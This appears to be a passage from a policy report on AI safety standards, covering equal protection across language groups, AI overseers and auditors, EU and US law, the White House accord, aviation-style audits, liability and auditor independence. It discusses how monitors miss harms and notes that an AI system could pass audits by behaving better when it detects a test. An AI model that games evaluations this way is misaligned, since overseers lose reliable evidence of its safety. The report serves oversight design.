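A cap is less wasteful than requiring equal risk. If English speakers face a 0.1% risk and Tamil speakers face 0.4%, a developer could equalize the risks by making the system four times as dangerous in English. That would not help meet a cap of 0.2%. The cap also stops requiring sacrifices from English speakers once Tamil speakers' risk is below it, whereas maximin would allow any increase in English speakers' risk that didn't make them the worst-off group.

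### What this requires of AI overseers

If an AI overseer applies the standard, the test must also cover its accuracy, because its errors could hide gaps between groups. The overseer's supplier should publish detection and false-positive rates for each group and language, along with the number of human-labelled cases used to calculate each rate.

These figures also affect how much testing a developer needs to do. Suppose an auditor catches only 45% of harmful conversations in Tamil. If it checks 1,500 Tamil conversations and flags none, this is weaker evidence of safety than a careful human review that found no harm in the same conversations. The developer would need about 3,300 conversations with no flags to be equally confident that the rate of harm is below 0.2%. Some of the test cases must also be new to the developer, because large models can do well on every group's training examples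 and still do badly on new examples from one group.

The labels should come partly from people in the group concerned, and the supplier should report their disagreements as well as the majority verdict. Some tests should involve harm to a person who isn't in the conversation, like the woman whose address the shop's agent revealed. An overseer that checks only whether the customer got what he wanted would count that conversation as a success.

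People also need a way to contest an overseer's decisions. If the overseer blocks a refund because it suspects fraud, the customer should get a reason in a language they understand and be able to appeal to a person with the power to reverse the decision. The same model would probably repeat its mistake if it reviewed the appeal. People without an account must also be able to appeal, and the shop should tell them when it discovers that its agent has exposed their data, since they may have no other way of finding out.

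Successful appeals can reveal errors that the tests missed, so the shop should count them by group where it can without collecting sensitive information. But few appeals from a group don't prove that the group is safe, because its members may not know about the process or may have good reasons not to trust it.

If a system fails for one group, the easiest response would be to stop serving that group. The shop could turn off its agent in Tamil and report no harm to Tamil-speaking customers. A better rule would make the shop offer them a comparable service, for example from human staff, until the agent passes. The shop also has to fix the English version if it can still reveal a Tamil speaker's address, because turning off the Tamil version protects only the people who would have used it.

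## Who could set and enforce such a standard?

No existing body can both set and enforce a safety standard that protects everyone. The European Union can fine AI developers and keep their models off its market, but its rules are mainly meant to protect people in Europe. The United States relies on a few state laws and a voluntary accord. The international bodies with the widest membership can write standards but can't enforce them. An international body could link national regulators by auditing them all, as one does in civil aviation, but aviation had several advantages that AI lacks.

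### The laws as of December 2026

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. But the European Commission couldn't investigate or fine anyone under these rules until 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). It can now demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and order a provider to reduce a risk (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

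These powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information. Companies must also test the most capable models for large-scale risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but the Act defines these risks by their effect on the EU market. A Hausa speaker in Nigeria benefits if a company fixes its model for everyone, but the Commission has no duty to check how the model behaves in Hausa.

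The EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, come closer to protecting each group. Suppliers will have to examine their data for bias and, where appropriate, state how well the system works for particular groups of people. But the rules have been delayed until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. National authorities will do much of the enforcement, so protection may depend on how well each country staffs its regulator.

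Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). This rule directly protects people who never use those systems.

In the United States, California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that addresses catastrophic risks, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also report critical incidents within 15 days, and they may not punish whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

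New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers above the same revenue threshold. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that these developers will have 72 hours to report a critical incident and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

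For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million US fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue, while the EU could fine it at least 3%. The gap widens for bigger companies because the US fines don't grow with revenue.

The state laws also do little to address how risk is distributed. An AI system that gave dangerous advice to a thousand suicidal users, one at a time, might never count as a catastrophic risk in California, because no single incident would be big enough. A developer could also comply with the laws even if its agent were twice as dangerous in Tamil as in English.

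### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks whether the controls work, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. The risks named in the accord include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems they weren't meant to access.

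The accord came without dates, but the companies agreed on some in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical controls |
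| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The auditors are due a month before the standards they will presumably check. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as calling these "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each company could write its own. As Stan notes, auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

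A company that misses a deadline breaks no law. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The government's AI task force used tougher language in October, when it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump has also talked about a ten-person board to police AI safety.

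The accord may still be useful as a first step. It mentions possible future laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A public promise also gives journalists, investors and customers something to hold a company to. But when protecting people would be expensive for a company, the accord does much less for them than the EU's rules do.

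### Who writes international standards?

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups of countries that could write standards for the most capable AI. AI safety institutes, such as UK AISI, are government bodies that study and test advanced models.

| Who takes part | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
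| Eleven like-minded signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the US, the EU and Japan | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| A globally inclusive body | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

The analysis describes common safety thresholds as "more achievable" among like-minded countries. Countries that tolerate different levels of risk will struggle to agree on a threshold, and each new member makes a compromise harder. A broad group can more easily agree on terminology, because it doesn't commit anyone to a particular level of protection.

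A universal standard's threshold for harm determines how much danger people have to live with, but the eleven signatories include no country in Africa or Latin America, and neither China nor India. If the signatories set the threshold and their companies sell the same models everywhere, people in Lagos or Hyderabad will live under a threshold that their governments had no part in choosing.

The most active inclusive body is SC 42, a joint committee of two standards organisations, ISO and IEC. In August 2024 it had 39 participating members and 26 observers, including Brazil, India and Rwanda, so roughly two-thirds of the world's countries were absent. Each participating country has an equal vote, but the delegates often lack deep expertise in AI and consult industry at home, which lets companies influence the result. ISO and IEC typically revise a standard only every five years, and they charge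 for most of their standards.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, had published 120 AI standards by March 2025 and had 130 more in development, according to its deputy head, Lamanauskas, in *Standards help unlock trustworthy AI opportunities for all*. The ITU is working with ISO, IEC and the UN's human rights office to bring human rights into technical standards. But a 2024 analysis mentions criticism that weak procedures at the ITU have let through poor or politically motivated proposals. These standards are voluntary unless a government writes them into law.

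The safety institutes have their own international network, which began in November 2024 with ten members. Kenya was the only African member. Such cooperation can already produce useful evidence, as the joint government test in ten languages showed, but the network can't order a company to do anything.

The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular global dialogue on AI governance. Every country can join the dialogue, but neither it nor the panel can issue binding rules. The Straits Times has reported that developing countries are calling for a bigger say and that Singapore has proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. Countries that join a framework convention usually accept general duties first and negotiate the details later. That could bring in more countries, but they would still face the difficult task of agreeing on thresholds.

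Dividing the work, as Roberts and Ziosi recommend, would help. A broad body could decide how much risk is tolerable, while a smaller group of technical institutes could write the tests and update them every few months. The broad body would still be slow, but it would make only the decisions for which legitimacy matters most.

### How aviation audits its regulators

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, writes minimum standards for pilots, aircraft, airports and air traffic control. It has no inspectors to enforce them on airlines. Each state does that through its own regulator, and some regulators are much better than others.

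In the mid-1990s, ICAO began assessing regulators that asked for it. Its members soon decided that voluntary assessments weren't enough, and since 1999 the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme has covered every member state. By the end of 2004, ICAO had audited about 180 of them.

ICAO's auditors work through the same list of several hundred questions in each state. They ask whether the state has an aviation law, enough qualified inspectors, a proper process for licensing airlines, and a way of making airlines fix faults. The regulator has to show evidence, such as inspection records. The state then gets a score, which ICAO calls effective implementation:

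effective implementation = satisfactory answers / applicable questions

A state with satisfactory answers to 540 of 600 questions scores 90% and must then submit a plan for correcting the other 60. ICAO now monitors states continuously and decides which ones to visit partly based on risk.

The score is an average, so it can hide a serious weakness. The 60 failures might include everything to do with inspecting licensed airlines. ICAO therefore issues a separate warning, called a significant safety concern, when a regulator creates an immediate risk by letting an airline or other operator continue below the minimum standards. It publishes unresolved concerns whatever the state's overall score. An AI standard could likewise combine an average score with a cap on the risk to each group.

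Thailand's case shows how the warning works. ICAO's audit in early 2015 found serious problems in how the country licensed its airlines, and in June ICAO published a significant safety concern. Japan and South Korea restricted new flights by Thai airlines. Thailand set up a new regulator and made its international airlines qualify again, and ICAO removed the warning in October 2017. ICAO couldn't fine Thailand or ground its aircraft, but other countries could refuse to let Thai planes land, and ICAO's findings gave them a trustworthy reason to do so.

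Progress elsewhere has been slower. The average score rose from around 60% in the early 2010s to just under 70% a decade later, and a shortage of qualified staff was among the most persistent weaknesses. Flying became much safer over the same period, but better aircraft and training contributed, so it is hard to say how much the audits helped.

A high score also doesn't guarantee good decisions. The United States scored well above average, yet its regulator approved the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. ICAO's audit checks whether a regulator has the necessary laws, staff and procedures, but it doesn't recheck each aircraft the regulator approves.

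### Where the comparison fails

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a similar system for AI. An international organisation would certify countries' oversight instead of inspecting companies itself. Participating countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, or to export specialised inputs such as AI chips to those countries.

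This would be harder to enforce than a ban on landing. A plane has to land somewhere, but people can use an AI model over the internet or download a copy. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), it can't recall them. The large data centres that train and run the most capable models are easier to find, so enforcement would work better against those models than against small ones.

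Countries also have weaker reasons to cooperate on AI than on aviation. Almost every government wants foreign planes to arrive safely, but governments that see AI as a source of military or economic power may not want outsiders examining their best models. They may also gain from a lower standard at home if the harm falls abroad.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) had spent about fifty years developing standards before it began mandatory audits, and plane crashes are hard to overlook. For AI, by contrast, there is no agreement on how much risk an agent should be allowed to pose to different groups of people, and many harms go unnoticed or unreported. International auditors could check whether a country has an AI regulator with enough staff, but they would have little basis for judging the regulator's results.

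The last difference matters most for universal protection. A safe aircraft protects all its passengers, whatever their nationality, but an AI system can be safe for customers who write in one language and dangerous for those who write in another. An audit programme copied from aviation would have to add questions that ICAO doesn't need, such as whether a country's regulator tests AI systems in every major language the country's people use.

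Even so, ICAO's central idea of auditing national oversight seems worth copying. Most of the companies that build frontier AI are in a few countries, but AI affects people in every country. Audits would give the other governments some evidence about regulators they currently have to take on trust, and could identify countries that need help. ICAO's history also suggests that a voluntary programme can become mandatory within a few years, although ICAO's members had already agreed on the standards.

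### What AI auditors could do for a regulator

A regulator that demands a developer's transcripts may receive far more than its staff can read. AI auditors could search them for violations, estimate how common each kind is, and suggest which cases a person should examine. They could also run the same tests in fifty languages, which few regulators could afford to do with human testers.

When violations are rare, most of an auditor's flags may be false alarms, so a flag should justify an investigation but not a fine. An AI overseer could reasonably pause an agent that seems to be deleting a hospital's records, because people can review the pause within minutes and undo it. Banning a model or penalising a company should require evidence that is checked by a person and open to challenge by the company.

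Regulators would also need to certify the AI auditors. Neither an auditor's supplier nor the developer whose systems it will judge should write the certification test. A public safety institute could keep a secret set of labelled test cases and replace any that leak. The certificate should cover the whole set-up, including the model, its instructions, the threshold for a flag and what happens when the model refuses to answer. Changing any of these could alter the results, so it should trigger a new test.

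To be 95% confident that an auditor catches more than 90% of violations, testers need to try it on 29 known violations, and it has to catch all of them. If it is allowed one miss, they need 46. To show a detection rate above 99%, they need 299 with no misses, or almost 3,000 for separate certificates in ten languages. METR's dataset has too few natural cases of reward hacking to certify an auditor to 99%, so that level would require a much larger effort. Certifying to 90% first would be more realistic, as long as nobody then treats the auditor as if it catches everything.

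### What EU law expects of human overseers

The AI Act will require suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard its output and stop it. The Act also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. For some uses of facial recognition, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

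The Act requires oversight by people, so an AI overseer can help them meet these requirements but can't replace them. If the online shop used AI to screen job applicants, it couldn't comply by having a second AI approve the first one's decisions. The AI overseer might itself count as high-risk in some uses, such as monitoring a company's employees.

Requiring a person to be present doesn't guarantee that they will notice harmful decisions. An employee who approves hundreds of AI decisions a day may do no better than Anthropic's paid testers, who missed most of the dangerous commands. Regulators should therefore test the person and the AI overseer together, with planted errors, and judge them by how many harmful decisions get through.

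### Who pays when the overseer is wrong?

An AI auditor has no money and no legal responsibility, so a person or company has to answer for its mistakes. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules treat software as a product. Someone injured by defective AI can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. If a defective component caused the harm, they can also claim from the component's maker. The supplier of an AI overseer could be liable as a component maker if its product is part of the shop's agent.

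The rules cover only some kinds of harm. They let people claim for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for lost business data, so the shop couldn't claim for its missing invoices. It would have to rely on its contract with the supplier. The woman whose address the agent revealed could claim if the disclosure led to an injury or medically recognised psychological harm. Otherwise she would probably need to use privacy law.

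A scandal over breast implants shows why certifiers need to be liable too. The German company TÜV Rheinland had certified the quality system of PIP, a French manufacturer that secretly filled implants with cheap industrial silicone. PIP knew when inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received its implants. By the time the fraud came to light in 2010, PIP was failing, so suing it was of little use. In 2021 a Paris appeals court held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

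An AI system could pass an audit by behaving better when it detects a test. Inspectors can visit a factory unannounced. AI auditors would need comparable access to records of real use, chosen without the developer's help and subject to rules that protect users' privacy.

A fair arrangement would let a victim claim the full amount from the agent's developer, even if an accredited auditor had passed the agent. The developer could then recover some of the money from the overseer's supplier if the overseer had performed worse than its certificate stated. The victim wouldn't have to prove which of several AI systems failed. The arrangement would also discourage developers from hiring the most lenient auditor, because passing an audit wouldn't protect them from claims.

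### The power of a common overseer

If thousands of companies used one certified overseer, whoever controlled it would have power over all of them. If the overseer could block any agent's actions, its supplier might change one rule and overnight stop every shop's agent from selling a certain book, or from sending data to one of the supplier's competitors. The supplier might also see records of what millions of people had asked their agents to do.

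A government could use the same overseer for surveillance or censorship and call it safety. This would take far fewer people than a traditional censor's office, so fewer employees could refuse or warn the public. A more accurate overseer is also better at finding dissidents.

Using several suppliers limits the damage any one of them can do, though their auditors may still share many mistakes. Separating the jobs also helps. A public body could set the rules, an independent institute could test the overseer, and the companies that run it could keep the transcripts on their own computers. Changes to the rules should be public, with time to object except in an emergency, and courts should be able to reverse them. These precautions would slow the response to a new threat, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff for any overseer with the power to block.

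### Do standards favour large companies?

Complying with safety rules costs money, and large companies can afford it more easily. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but 10% at one that earns $10 million. Large companies can also afford staff to sit on standards committees, where they may argue for tests that suit their company's products.

The secrecy of the US government's voluntary framework for reviewing new models before release adds to the problem. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that companies working with open weights don't know whether they could submit their models. Some argue that being left out may be worse than being included, because customers could prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

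The US state laws partly address this objection by applying their main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But a small company's agent can also reveal someone's address, and the harm to the victim is the same. It makes more sense to base the duties on what a system can do and how many people it affects, and to reduce the cost of complying. Governments could publish the rules, pay for shared tests, and let a small company that builds on a certified model test only what it has changed.

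### Can an audit become a façade?

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the main requirements of a proposed federal framework, including third-party audits, depend on prerequisites the framework doesn't state. An auditor needs an agreed standard, access to the right records and a reliable way to measure compliance. If any of these is missing, the company still gets a report, which the public may mistake for evidence of safety.

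Existing evaluations also tend to measure the wrong things. Eric Syphard, who heads AI at the contractor Booz Allen, says in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that many don't check how often a model creates security flaws or how much its answers vary with the wording of a prompt. Some began as ways to advertise what new models could do.

The way auditors are paid can make this worse. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings.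 These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The Gujarat experiment is good evidence that audits don't have to be a façade and that fixing them doesn't depend on finding unusually honest people, although it changed several things at once and factories with smokestacks are easier to measure than AI systems. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Illinois has until 2028 to avoid that arrangement, for instance by assigning auditors from an approved list and paying them from a common fund.

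### Are the evaluators independent?

Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too close to the leading AI companies. Critics have singled out people at METR, which took part in the Hugging Face investigation, for their ties to those companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and whose members have long worried about AI catastrophe. One of the investigation's leaders is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee has also left to work at METR.

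METR replies that it takes no funding from frontier AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a leading developer are well suited to evaluating its models. This is a fair point, since an outsider with no ties might not know where to look. The alternatives have conflicts of interest too. A contractor may want to sell the company other services, and Elon Musk's suggestion that American and Chinese developers review one another's models would put competitors in charge of the reviews.

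Personal ties are a good reason for evaluators to disclose their interests and stay out of some cases, but they aren't evidence that a particular finding is wrong. Readers can also check some of the Hugging Face report's claims against what the agents wrote.

Dependence on the company's permission looks like the bigger problem. The Hugging Face researchers worked within OpenAI's limits and had to consider the risk of discouraging future invitations. An evaluator with no personal ties to the industry would face the same pressure. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' openness is welcome but rests "only" on goodwill. The EU has done the most to change this. Its Commission can now demand access to a model even if the developer disliked its findings about the previous one.
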